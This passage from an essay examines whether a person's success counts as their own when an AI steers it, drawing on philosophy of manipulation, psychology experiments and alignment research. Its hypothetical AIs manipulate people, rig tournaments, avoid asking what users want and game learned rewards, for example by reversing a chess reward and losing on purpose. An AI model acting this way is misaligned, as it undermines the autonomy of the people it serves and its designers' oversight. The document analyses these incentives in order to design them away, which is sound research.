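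Deery and Nahmias later argued in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that the speed of light makes it impossible for anyone to do what Diana does. Suppose a chain of 5,000 dominoes takes exactly 500 seconds to fall and then switches on a "Happy New Year" sign. Just as you push the first domino, a solar flare leaves the sun, and its radiation arrives 500 seconds later and disables the switch. You couldn't have known about the flare, because no signal of it could have reached you before you pushed.

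Diana has the same problem on a larger scale. If aliens thirty light years away send us a message at the moment she makes the zygote, it will arrive around the time of the planned theft, and Manny may be at home watching the news instead of stealing. So even in a deterministic universe, she can't be certain of the result unless she stays around to make corrections. Deery and Nahmias don't think she has manipulated anyone if she merely hopes for a theft and gets one.

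In *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, Torek says that Diana's control "usurps" Manny's, because she gets her theft however he deliberates, since she could use many other motives to produce it. An ordinary past doesn't control Danny in this way. The best-supported laws of physics let us calculate the past from the present as well as the future from the past, so if Danny had decided differently, the microscopic state of the universe thirty years earlier would have had to be different too. His past, unlike Diana's goal, therefore isn't fixed independently of what the agent decides.

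These arguments may work for Danny, but they do little for Ines. De Marco and Cyr point out that people control and manipulate one another all the time without predicting perfectly. An AI whose forecasts are right 80% of the time is more firmly linked to her win than she is, and it needs to forecast only a few days ahead. Deery and Nahmias themselves allow that some short-range predictions on Earth could succeed. Torek's observation is more useful to a designer, and it leads back to the policy-level comparison.

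### If Manny acts freely

Michael McKenna, who introduced the terms "hard-line" and "soft-line", thinks compatibilists should defend Manny's freedom. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (McKenna 2014) calls soft-line replies "ill-advised". As Tierney and Glick explain it, he worries that whenever a compatibilist finds a condition that the manipulated person fails to meet, an opponent can redesign the case so that the person meets it. An optimizer would likewise redesign its plan to meet an authorship condition.

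McKenna developed his reply in response to four cases by Derk Pereboom, in all of which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish just before he decides.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community trained him to.
4. He grew up in the ordinary way, in a deterministic universe.

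Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in case 1 and that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in case 4 either. McKenna starts from case 4 instead. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in that case, and so should be undecided about it. If the cases don't differ in any way that matters, that person should also be undecided about case 1.

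As De Marco and Cyr report, McKenna adds that some new parents and religious converts change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change. He also suggests that our intuitions developed alongside everyday practices and may not be much use in very different situations.

The novel provides the strongest case for this view. Suppose Diana designs Manny to write one, and Danny writes the same one without being part of anyone's plan. They have the same doubts, throw away the same drafts and solve the same problems with the same skill. Neither chose his genes or his parents. If Danny can be the author even though his beginning was pure luck, it's hard to see why Diana's purpose should prevent Manny from being the author, when it makes no difference to anything in his life. Frankfurt agrees that what matters is how people choose, not where the conditions that led to the choice came from.

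This seems right about whose novel it is, at least when the planner acts before the person exists. It is less convincing when the planner changes an adult. Mele describes Chuck, who enjoys killing people and deliberately made himself that way. Suppose manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a very kind woman, and he starts doing charitable work. Some philosophers would praise him, but De Marco and Cyr expect many people to think he deserves no credit.

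McKenna's reversal also leaves us undecided, but a designer has to choose a score. Giving Ines's rigged win partial credit to reflect the doubt can bring back the incentive to rig the tournament.

Ruth may also want more than McKenna's argument offers her. John Martin Fischer has suggested that a case like Manny's makes us doubt whether he is autonomous, and that people can be responsible without being autonomous. Ruth could likewise agree that a planned novel is hers and still prefer a life that nobody has planned.

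### The surer the plan, the less it counts

William James compared Romeo with iron filings, in a passage that Usher quotes. If you put a card between the filings and a magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds a way round or over it. Agents can reach the same end by many routes, which makes their decisions stable causes. An optimizer is an extreme example because it does nothing except find routes to its goal.

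This puts the two halves of the objective in conflict. When an AI estimates how likely a plan is to produce $X$, it averages over the circumstances it might be in. If these are roughly the nearby worlds that we use to measure stability, its estimate equals $s_o$. So the more reliably the AI secures $X$, the more it becomes the source of $X$. Once $s_o$ exceeds $s_p$, the score drops to zero.

The objective doesn't contradict itself, however. Its best plan is to make the person's own link to the success as firm as possible and keep the AI's link no firmer than that. Under this plan, Ines gets a coach and a 60% chance of winning. If the AI also used its forecasts to choose the seating plan, she would win at least about 80% of the time, but none of those wins would count toward the objective. So the AI can help her, but it must not use its forecasts to choose between ways of helping.

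An AI can make the person's own link firmer in a bad way. Suppose it gives Ruth an obsession with finishing her novel, so strong that she would write through illness, hunger and divorce. Once she has the obsession, she finishes in 98% of nearby worlds. Implanting it works 95% of the time, and the AI does nothing else, so the AI's link is $s_o = 0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.93$. Her link is firmer, so the novel counts as hers. In general, an AI that acts only through the person's decision, and does the same thing in all circumstances, can't have a firmer link than the person does.

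A designer could separately forbid changes to people's values that bypass their ability to assess them. De Marco and Cyr find that views that focus on such bypassing handle many cases that theories about the manipulator get wrong. In one case, an electromagnetic storm alters the brain of Natalie, a kind woman, while she sleeps, and she becomes a killer. But these views can't explain what is wrong in Manny's case, since he had no abilities to bypass when Diana made him. They also don't apply to the seating plan, which changes nothing in Ines.

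The ban also can't be absolute. In another of Mele's examples, a manipulator uses subliminal messages about once a day to give a man called Carl a resistible urge to eat a snack. Carl gives in about 5% of the time. It would be odd if his responsibility for those snacks depended on where the urge came from.

### Capping the influence, or letting go of the last step

Suppose a designer sets a fixed ceiling instead, and says that the AI's link may never exceed 0.6. The AI can then choose the seating plan by forecast in one tournament out of five, at random, and leave the other four to chance. Its link to her winning is

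$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.999 \approx 0.6,$$

which meets the ceiling. But whenever it does use the forecast, Ines's win is as staged as it was before.

A weak link can also come from incompetence. De Marco and Cyr imagine a trainee neurosurgeon who operates on a kind woman, Nelida, to turn her into a killer. The operation works by luck, and she shoots her neighbour. When he tries it on other patients, most die, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. Almost any change would have made the first operation fail, so the surgeon's link to the killing is weak, and Nelida counts as the killing's source. Yet she seems no more responsible than if an expert had operated. A cap would therefore allow an AI to manipulate people if it did so incompetently.

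The other idea is to let the AI set something up and then withdraw, leaving the last step to a mechanism that can't adapt. It might choose a seating plan on Monday, seal it in an envelope and switch off before the tournament on Saturday. It loses some control, because it can't respond to anything that happens after Monday. But switching off doesn't undo what it has arranged. De Marco and Cyr argue that manipulators who die straight after an operation have still taken away their victims' freedom.

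Buckareff (2025) makes a similar point about devices in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. If a surgeon implants a device that intervenes between a person's intention and her movement, the device carries out the surgeon's intentions by proxy, even though it has none of its own. Buckareff discusses interference inside the brain, so the argument doesn't directly cover an envelope, but the envelope also carries out a choice that the AI made because it foresaw the result.

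A pair of cases from De Marco and Cyr shows why the designer must look at the whole plan and not just the mechanism. Mac is driving a truck carrying a machine that can rewrite people's values. A coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal happens to hit Claudia, who is on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour. In one version, Mac has never heard of Claudia. In the other, he was driving to her house to use the machine on her. A slight change in the traffic would have prevented the accident in both versions, but in the second he would have used the machine on Claudia later anyway, so his decision is firmly linked to the killing.

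De Marco and Cyr think it strange for Claudia's responsibility to depend on whether the planner would have tried again. They have a point about Claudia, who has lost just as much either way. But the distinction is worth keeping for an optimizer, because an AI that would have tried again isn't leaving the result to chance.

If the AI has already changed the person, leaving the last step undetermined doesn't restore her authorship either. In another case, manipulators give a kind woman, Sally, a killer's values, but whether she will kill her neighbour or his son is undetermined until the end. De Marco and Cyr think she isn't fully responsible whichever she chooses. Similarly, if an AI implants Ruth's ambition, leaving open which of two plots she will use doesn't make the novel hers.

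The envelope can pass the comparison with Ines's own link only if the AI picks the seating plan without regard to who would win, in which case the organizers could have drawn lots instead. If its forecast on Monday is any better than a guess, the AI chooses a plan that makes her more likely to win, so $s_o$ is above 0.5 and the AI's link is stronger than hers.

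## What do experiments show about credit and the feeling of control?

When an AI uses a forecast to choose Ines's seating plan, her win differs from one under a randomly drawn plan only in what the AI was aiming for. Philosophers disagree about whether a planner's intention can make a person's success less their own, and psychologists have tested whether ordinary people think it does.

### The government and the food shortage

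In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw gave people one of two versions of a story about a small Eastern European country in the 1950s. In both, the government wrecks farm machinery and burns food stores, the city runs out of food, and some industrial workers hear on government news that a nearby village has plenty. They raid the village, steal the food and kill innocent people. In one version, the government planned all this to start a war. In the other, it destroyed the food by mistake while launching an economic programme. Nothing suggests that the workers know of any plan, so they face the same hunger either way.

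The 78 people in Study 1 rated how much they agreed that the workers should take the blame. Their average rating was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when the government intended it.

Study 2, with 334 people, tested a finer difference. The government always intends the workers to attack a particular village, Shaki, but in one version they attack a different one. Participants rated the workers' blame at 4.27 for attacking the other village and 3.89 for attacking Shaki. The gap is small, but the famine and the plot were the same in both versions, and only the match between plan and result changed. People blamed the government about equally in both. This is close to the earlier suggestion that an arranger spoils a success by fitting the arrangement closely to it.

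Phillips and Shaw conclude that the fit matters because people see the planner as controlling the person from a distance. Their Study 4 tested whether people instead treat blame as a fixed amount, so that a guiltier government leaves less for the workers. It used four different stories, with 189 people and then another 405. The extent to which people thought the planner had *made* the person act explained the drop in blame, but how badly they thought the planner had behaved didn't. Study 5, with 300 people, tested whether people imagine that a deliberate famine is worse. They thought the situation contributed equally in both versions, but their agreement that the planner made the person act still rose from 3.51 to 5.27.

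The conclusion is a little less secure than the drop in blame, because it rests on ratings that the same people gave within minutes of each other. Study 3, with 123 people, was the first to link the causal judgment to blame. In that study, Phillips and Shaw also tested whether blame shapes the causal judgment instead, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Phillips and Shaw also discuss an earlier experiment by Lagnado and Channon that found no such effect. In the scenario, a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and calls an ambulance, the ambulance centre ignores the call, and he dies. People blamed the centre just as much when the overdose was deliberate as when it was an accident. Phillips and Shaw suggest this is because the wife wanted her husband dead but never intended the centre to ignore her.

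If they are right, the authorship condition has the awkward side effect of giving the AI the kind of intention that changed people's judgments. An AI that aims for Ruth to write the novel intends her action as well as the result, whereas one that aims only for the novel to exist has no particular intention about what she does.

### Changing a mind or changing its surroundings

The food shortage influences the workers from outside. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) compared this kind of influence with tampering inside the head in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using six stories with the same structure. In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and a man called Cedric falls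 backwards and dies.

Each experiment after the first adds one element to what the tourist does. People rated the businessman's responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. The table shows results for the versions in which the businessman is more of an agent. From the fifth experiment on, this means he intends to kill Cedric. The labels come from the Manhattan story, but the averages cover all six stories.

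| What changes about the tourist | Businessman's rating before | Businessman's rating after | Reliable drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A tourist with a mind-altering pill replaces a pigeon with a nut | 5.74 | 3.52 | Yes |
| 2. A clumsy tourist replaces the pigeon | 2.77 | 2.75 | No |
| 3. He drops the nut on purpose | 3.96 | 3.63 | No |
| 4. He foresees that the businessman will jump | 3.92 | 4.20 | No |
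| 5. He intends the businessman to jump | 5.83 | 5.47 | Yes |
| 6. He intends Cedric's death | 5.44 | 4.87 | Yes |
| 7. He uses the pill instead of splashing hot coffee | 5.42 | 3.63 | Yes |

The last row compares two ways of causing the same killing. With the nut, the tourist knows that the businessman would rather kill someone than get scalded, and arranges the splash. With the pill, the tourist makes the businessman want to kill. Murray and Lombrozo call this *bypassing*, because it goes around the person's normal reasoning. Bypassing lowers the rating by 1.79 points, about three times as much as intending the death does, and only it brings the average below the midpoint of the scale.

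The smaller effects need some caution. The story in which the tourist plans the death and uses hot coffee scored 4.87 in one of the last two experiments and 5.42 in the other. This difference between two groups judging the same story is about as large as the apparent effect of the intention to kill.

The smaller effects may not be due to manipulation either. Murray and Lombrozo found that the businessman's intentions also lowered the *tourist's* responsibility, although nothing the businessman did could have influenced the tourist. People seem to hold each person somewhat less responsible when someone else in the chain wants the same thing. The planner's effect on the person clearly exceeded the effect in the other direction only in the two experiments with bypassing.

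Their explanation resembles Deery and Nahmias's idea of a causal source. The more steps a planner intends, the more firmly the outcome follows from the planner's aims, and the less it depends on anyone else's. In their example of a success, a hockey player deliberately deflects a teammate's shot into the net. They expect us to give the shooter less credit than if the puck had bounced off the other player by accident, but they didn't test this.

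These results suggest that most people would still hold the person largely responsible in the earlier cases of the seating plan and the lured-away rivals, but not in the case where an AI implants an obsession in Ruth. The fourth experiment also fits the view that foresight is harmless until the planner acts on it, although the tourist in that experiment foresees only the jump, not the death.

### Does the pattern carry over to credit?

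Both sets of experiments are about blame for harm. In every story somebody robs, injures or kills someone, and a lower rating excuses the person who did it. Ruth, however, is asking whether a planner's intention would take away something she wants to keep.

The closest evidence comes from Cova's *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, which varied whether the planned act was good or bad. In some versions, a scientist called Dr Z raises an orphan, Bill, and arranges the major events of his childhood so that he will one day kill Mrs White. In others, Bill saves her. Cova combined questions about Bill's responsibility, praise or blame, and reward or punishment into a rating from −3 to 3. Among 391 people, the scientist's plan lowered Bill's rating for the killing from 2.61 to 1.29. His rating for the rescue fell from 1.44 to 1.31, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

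Cova then tested versions of the story of Diana and Manny. In a study of 532 people, the goddess's involvement lowered ratings of a man's responsibility for killing his aunt from 2.73 to 1.90. When he instead used his inheritance to found a homeless shelter, people gave him about the same credit whether or not a goddess had made him (2.06 and 2.14). In a further study using the wallet, the goddess's involvement made no reliable difference to responsibility ratings for a man who returned it and slightly lowered them for a man who kept it.

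Cova argues that people excuse a manipulated person when they think the act didn't come from his true self. Since people tend to believe that everyone is good deep down, they see a planned kindness as the man's own but a planned murder as foreign to him. This explanation predicts the results well. It is less informative about Ruth, because writing a novel or winning at chess is neither kind nor cruel, and people may have no fixed opinion about whether a chess win comes from someone's true self.

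In the goddess stories, Diana also knows what the man will do when she creates him, but the text never says that she *wants* him to do it. If intention is what matters, these stories may understate its effect. The story of Dr Z doesn't have this problem, since he has a definite aim.

Some of Cova's other ratings did fall for good acts. People thought that the man who returned the wallet acted less freely if the goddess had made him (1.74, against 2.42 with no goddess). They also agreed less that he was "the one who is morally responsible" than when a goddess merely predicted what he would do (2.08 against 2.46), though their agreement was not reliably different from when there was no goddess. So people can give someone full credit for a deed and still think that another's planning made him less free.

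Praise may also follow rules of its own. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024) reports that people judged acts beyond the call of duty to be less likely than dutiful ones and more deserving of praise. Yet praise didn't shrink in Cova's shelter story when the goddess's planning made the gift certain, even though readers knew that she saw a 100% chance of it.

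Nobody in these stories succeeds with secret help, such as by winning a tournament that someone rigged or finishing a book that an AI steered them through. A designer who wants to know how people judge such cases would have to ask people about them.

### Why a survey can't settle it

If someone did ask, and most people said Ines's win was less her own, philosophers who take the hard line on Manny could still reply that those people are mistaken.

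Cova's results give us a reason to take this possibility seriously. The same kind of planning lowered blame but did not change credit. The ratings fit two explanations. A planner's intention may matter only when the act is bad, which would need some defence, or people's wish to see others as good at heart may affect their judgment about who did what.

Mele doubts that the judgments of people with no training tell us much about complicated theoretical questions. He would rather ask people who have thought hard about free will and remain undecided. Cova answers that moral responsibility comes from attitudes and practices that existed before philosophy, and isn't a technical notion that experts discovered. An account that ignored those attitudes and practices, he argues, would be about something else. He adds that he is an expert and has never shared the intuition behind the argument about Manny.

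I think Cova is right that a theory of responsibility has to be checked against ordinary judgment at some point. But an optimizer working for Ruth needs to know what *she* wants. If she wants a success that nobody planned, a planned one isn't what she wants, even if 88% of people in a survey would call it hers. The surveys are more useful as a warning that many people do treat a planner's intention as relevant, so a designer shouldn't assume that it wouldn't matter to Ruth.

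### Asking the person whether she did it

Letting Ruth judge might be simpler. When the novel is finished, the AI could ask her how strongly she feels that she wrote it, and score her answer. Psychologists call this feeling the *sense of agency*.

*Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) summarizes three conditions that the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed for the experience of conscious will. The intention must come just before the action, the result must match what the person expected, and the person's own thoughts must be the only *apparent* cause. Secret help can meet all three conditions. For example, Ruth might be searching for a sentence when a stranger secretly helps by saying something close to it within earshot. She had the intention first, she gets what she was looking for, and she has no reason to suspect the stranger.

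Kasahara and colleagues tested how much outside help people can get with a movement and still feel that they made it. They attached electrodes to people's forearms so that a pulse of current would make the ring finger tap a touchscreen. Twelve people had to tap as soon as a target appeared, and the pulse came at a random moment around that time. After each tap, they rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). The average rating was 1.25 when the pulse came together with the target, far too early for anyone to react, and 5.13 when the pulse made them up to 80 milliseconds faster than usual.

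If $g$ is the number of milliseconds gained, the curve that Kasahara and colleagues fitted to all 600 taps amounts to

$$\text{felt authorship} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,0.017\,(g-77.6)}},$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. A gain of 80 milliseconds gives 0.49, and a gain of 160 gives 0.20. So the feeling fades gradually, and at the timing they recommend, about half of it is left.

Their second experiment is more telling because effort changed how the tap felt without measurably changing the tap. Twelve new people received the pulse 160 milliseconds after the target, sometimes while trying to tap and sometimes while relaxing. Trying made no reliable difference to how soon the finger landed, so the machine seems to have caused the tap in both cases. But their ratings averaged 1.1 when they relaxed and were much higher when they tried.

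People noticed the help more when it worked against what they were trying to do. In *Myo Action* (2026), Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues had twelve people tap for a green light and hold still for a red one. With an older method that fired on both colours, people rated their feeling of control at 3.5 on green and 1.5 on red. Their own device waits for the first electrical signal in the person's muscle and then speeds up the movement. Its ratings were 5.3 on green and 6.1 on red, and it saved about 23 milliseconds in a simpler test without red lights. The feeling was fairly accurate here, since the device was meant to stay off unless the person had started to move.

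An AI that stages Ruth's success doesn't need such a device, because it pushes her only toward things she already wants. People most easily notice that something else is in control when they get a red light, and Ruth never gets the equivalent of one.

Finger-tap experiments are limited evidence about work such as writing a novel. The movements last a fraction of a second, the groups are small, and all the participants knew they were wearing electrodes. The ratings also vary with the set-up. *Primed Action* (Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes, 2025) reports that in a replication of the 2019 work, ratings of the same kind of stimulation differed between two parts of the study. Tanaka and colleagues themselves tested a magnetic pulse to the brain that was too weak to move the hand. People felt about as much in control as with a sham pulse, but the main analysis found no reliable gain in speed, so the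 pulse may have given them little help to notice.

Computer games would be a better test, since a game can secretly help a player for hours. In the *Myo Action* study, people also played a simple jumping game with the device on, and one said it had saved them from losing. But the participants knew about the device, and seven of the twelve described the experience as a kind of collaboration. The matchmaking system that times a player's wins has been tested only in simulation, so no player had a chance to notice it. Some evidence suggests that people detect small amounts of help. According to Tanaka and colleagues, even a slight automatic boost to a mouse cursor reduces the sense of control.

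That should worry a designer who scores the feeling of control, because the AI would have a reason to avoid help that people notice. If it had to choose between a teacher whose help Ruth can see and a series of hints that she takes for her own ideas, it would get a higher rating from the hints. The score would also underrate some things people do entirely by themselves. In Kasahara and colleagues' second experiment, people sometimes tapped without any help while a harmless current tingled on their skin, and they rated those taps 6.4 on average instead of 7.

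## Can the incentive to steer the person be removed?

Every authorship condition so far gives the AI a reason to influence the person. If Ruth's novel counts only when it comes from her own effort, the AI can raise its score by getting her to work harder, whether it does that by finding her a good teacher or by having her threatened with eviction. Some alignment researchers have tried computing the AI's score so that certain ways of influencing a person can't raise it, rather than defining authorship or sorting influences into good and bad.

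### What does an AI have reason to control?

The approach relies on *causal influence diagrams*, which are drawings of decision problems where arrows run from causes to effects. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes such a diagram as a causal network with two extra kinds of node. At a decision node, the agent chooses an action based on what it observes, and the utility nodes make up its score. All other nodes describe the rest of the world. For Ruth, part of the diagram is

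$$\text{AI's action} \rightarrow \text{Ruth's effort} \rightarrow \text{novel} \rightarrow \text{score}.$$

*Agent Incentives* (2021) used these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, an AI has this incentive over some part of the world if it could change its score by influencing that part separately from everything else its action affects. If the diagram has no chain of arrows from the AI's action through Ruth's effort to the score, the AI can't have a control incentive over her effort, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If there is such a chain, the AI has the incentive for at least some probabilities and payoffs.

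The test works only if the diagram shows every real causal link. A designer who left out the arrow from Ruth's effort to the novel would wrongly conclude that the AI had no reason to influence her.

Researchers still use these diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to study how to get an AI to report what it knows. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists earlier work that applied the same framework to AIs that tamper with their own rewards and to recommenders that polarize their users.

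### The path-specific objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) contains the proposal closest to Ruth's problem. It calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. One example is a person's political beliefs. It may be wrong for a designer to rank those beliefs at all, and a designer entitled to rank them might still do it badly. Ruth's desire to write is similar, since nobody has a formula for how much she ought to want to write.

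Leaving the delicate part, such as people's tastes, out of the reward doesn't remove the incentive to change it. If predictable users click more, a recommender rewarded for clicks still gains by making people's tastes more predictable.

Let $U(a, z)$ be the AI's total score if it takes action $a$ while the delicate part follows the course $z$. Let $Z(a)$ be the course that the delicate part would really take after action $a$, and let $\bar{a}$ be a default action, such as doing nothing. An ordinary optimizer picks the action with the highest expected value of

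$$U(a, Z(a)).$$

An optimizer with a *path-specific objective* instead uses

$$U(a, Z(\bar{a})).$$

Each action gets the score it would have earned if the delicate part had behaved as it would under the default. The AI's action still affects everything else. (The full formula also assumes a policy for the AI's later actions.) In the diagram, this scoring rule deletes the arrows through which the action reaches the delicate part, so the AI no longer has a control incentive over it.

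Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The robot can push the person into a river, which gives no reward in itself but clears the way.

An ordinary optimizer barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. If the person's position is instead treated as delicate, with a default of staying where they are, barging and then taking the short path scores 0, because the score is calculated as if the person were still blocking the way. The long path scores 1, so the robot takes it.

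In this example a designer could just penalize barging, and a penalty of 11 would have made the ordinary robot's total −1. But the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to write.

The robot still reacts to what it finds, so if the person is already in the river, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tried a fallible version that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes barges by accident, then uses the cleared path on purpose. They think this is often what we want, but it would be unsettling in a helper. If an AI accidentally made Ruth obsessed with her novel, it would have no reason to undo the damage and would plan around the obsession.

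### Influence without a motive

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective on simulated recommendation systems, using a set-up by David Krueger and others. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. A system earned a point for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and users grew more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best systems replaced the worst. This selection favoured systems that made their users' tastes more predictable.

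The path-specific versions treated users' preferences as delicate, so the simulation chose which systems to copy by how well they would have done if those preferences had followed a default course. Loyalty was not treated as delicate, because there is nothing wrong with earning it through good service.

Preferences drifted more slowly than under the ordinary objective, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But some drift remained. Even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw. An accurate system repeatedly showed them the same topics, so it changed their tastes faster even though its objective didn't reward doing so.

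The method must therefore also assume that side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad, which Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. A single example can show that a system is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

Ruth, unlike a puzzle box, may change even when the AI isn't trying to change her. Suppose an AI answers all her research questions promptly and well. After a year she may be unable to write a page without it. Her dependence would be a side effect, and the path-specific objective would give the AI no reason to prevent it.

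*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a separate term, *impact incentive*, for a tendency to influence something whether or not the influence helps the agent score, which includes side effects. This matters for authorship because side effects may affect Ruth's success differently from influence that helps the agent score. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal. Removing the control incentive should therefore remove the kind of intention that made people blame the hungry workers less. That is a gain for Ruth if she cares mainly about not being part of someone's plan, but it may not be enough if she cares about what happens to her.

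### What is left for the AI to do?

On its own, the method gives the wrong result for Ruth. Suppose the objective is only that the novel exists, and her effort is delicate. The AI then has no reason to influence her effort, but it can still write the book itself and receive the full score. So either the authorship condition has to stay in the score, or the text has to be delicate too. In what follows, the first-draft condition stays, and the AI scores nothing for ghostwriting or altering tournament results.

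A designer must also decide what to hold at its default. If it is everything Ines would have done without the AI, then lessons are worthless, because without the AI there would have been none for her to attend. Her chess moves would also belong to games against different opponents. If it is only her character, including how she responds to events, then threats work again. Ruth already tends to work harder when her home is at stake, so the AI can make her work harder by threatening eviction, without changing her character.

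A compromise is to hold fixed what Ines wants and how many hours she practises, but let the AI affect what she does in those hours. The table uses this version, with invented numbers and the assumption that a coach helps only by making her practice more useful.

| Plan | Her real chance of winning | Score with her aims and effort delicate | Score with the entrants and schedule delicate too |
|---|---|---|---|
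| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scare her into practising twice as long | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lure her two strongest rivals away | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| Find her a good coach | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If only Ines's aims and effort are treated as delicate, the AI has nothing to gain from scaring her. It lures her rivals away instead, because that works without changing her.

If the designer also marks the entrants and the schedule as delicate, the coach becomes the AI's best option. Choosing the seating plan by forecast no longer helps, because the AI is scored as if the organizers' own plan had been used. This is the result we wanted. But the AI could still give her opponents a noisy hotel room, unless the designer marked hotel rooms as delicate too.

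The safest list would make everything delicate, including Ines's skill. Every route from the AI's action to her win then passes through something that stays at its default, so the action drops out of the formula:

$$U(a, Z(\bar{a})) = U(Z(\bar{a})).$$

Every plan scores 0.5, so the AI has no reason to rig the tournament or to find her a coach. A designer who wants it to help has to leave some route open, so it makes sense to start by treating everything as delicate and then permit particular routes, such as lessons.

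Even then, the objective restricts which causes the AI can use, but not how precisely it can steer the outcome by choosing among the permitted ones. Of the fifty good coaches, the one with whom the AI foresees a win still gets the highest score.

### Rigging what the AI learns

So far Ines's goal has been fixed. But an AI may have to find out what someone wants. If its score depends on the answer, it has an incentive to influence the answer. The AI that turned the girl from a violinist into a runner had this incentive.

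Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give two definitions that help here. A *reward function* is a rule that scores what the agent does, and in their setting the agent learns this rule while acting on it. The learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's choices can't change what it should expect to learn on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi] \text{ is the same for every policy } \pi,$$

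where $R$ is the reward function it ends up with. This must hold at every stage, given what has happened so far. The process is *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world that its actions can't change.

They explain the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1.

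- If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child's expectation is the same whichever parent they ask. The process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still settles the career, so the process is influenceable.
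- If the parents always agree, asking just reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but the second case shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how bad the result can be. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gets the point if the other side wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward and loses on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

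An authorship condition that constrains only averages can still let the AI steer the person. Suppose a designer requires the AI to leave Ines's overall chance of winning at 0.5. The AI could obey while making her win the tournaments she hardly prepared for and lose the others.

Riggable learning can also make an agent avoid questions. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent could have worked this out. But until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers, so it never asked and went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own scoring but −0.1 by the correct reward function. An AI that scores well while Ruth wants to write would likewise have a reason not to ask whether she still does.

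Their solution is to define the target by what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to "maximize the reward that someone writes in this envelope in an hour" has an incentive to write the reward itself. Telling it to "maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope if we had never switched you on" removes that incentive, because nothing the agent writes can change what would have been there. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their own method in which the learning process is the delicate part.

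For the girl, the target would be whatever she would have wanted at seventeen without the AI. The AI would then have no reason to show her films about runners. But if she had come to love running for good reasons of her own while the AI was around, it would keep working towards the violin. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. So a designer who wants the AI to listen when Ruth says she would rather be a gardener has to give up some protection against rigging.

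### Which default?

Both methods compare the actual person with the person as she would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how she would have been: simulate what would happen if a trusted policy ran instead, use a rule for how people usually change, or assume that she stays as she is now. In the recommender simulation, all three reduced drift by similar amounts, though simulating a trusted policy worked slightly better.

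A default of doing nothing can make good help look less valuable than it is. Suppose that of 100 people like Ruth, left alone, 30 finish their novels, 60 give up, and 10 keep going but lack the skill to finish. A writing teacher would raise the number who finish to 50, partly because people whose pages are improving are less likely to quit. But if the decision to give up is delicate, the 60 still count as having given up. The teacher can then raise the score only from 0.3 to 0.4, which leaves out half of the benefit.

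The default can also go wrong in the other direction. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) group the path-specific objective with others that evaluate events by the preferences people would have had without the AI. They test this kind of objective on five small examples. It does well in the one where an AI could turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, because his original self doesn't want that, but they judge the result bad in two others.

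One of these closely resembles Ruth's case. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't doing anything about it. If an AI motivates him, he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. Without the AI he would have kept his ambition, so the objective scores his new life by that ambition, and the AI does better by continuing to encourage him. Its score rises because he writes poetry, which also changes his preferences, though the change itself adds nothing to the score.

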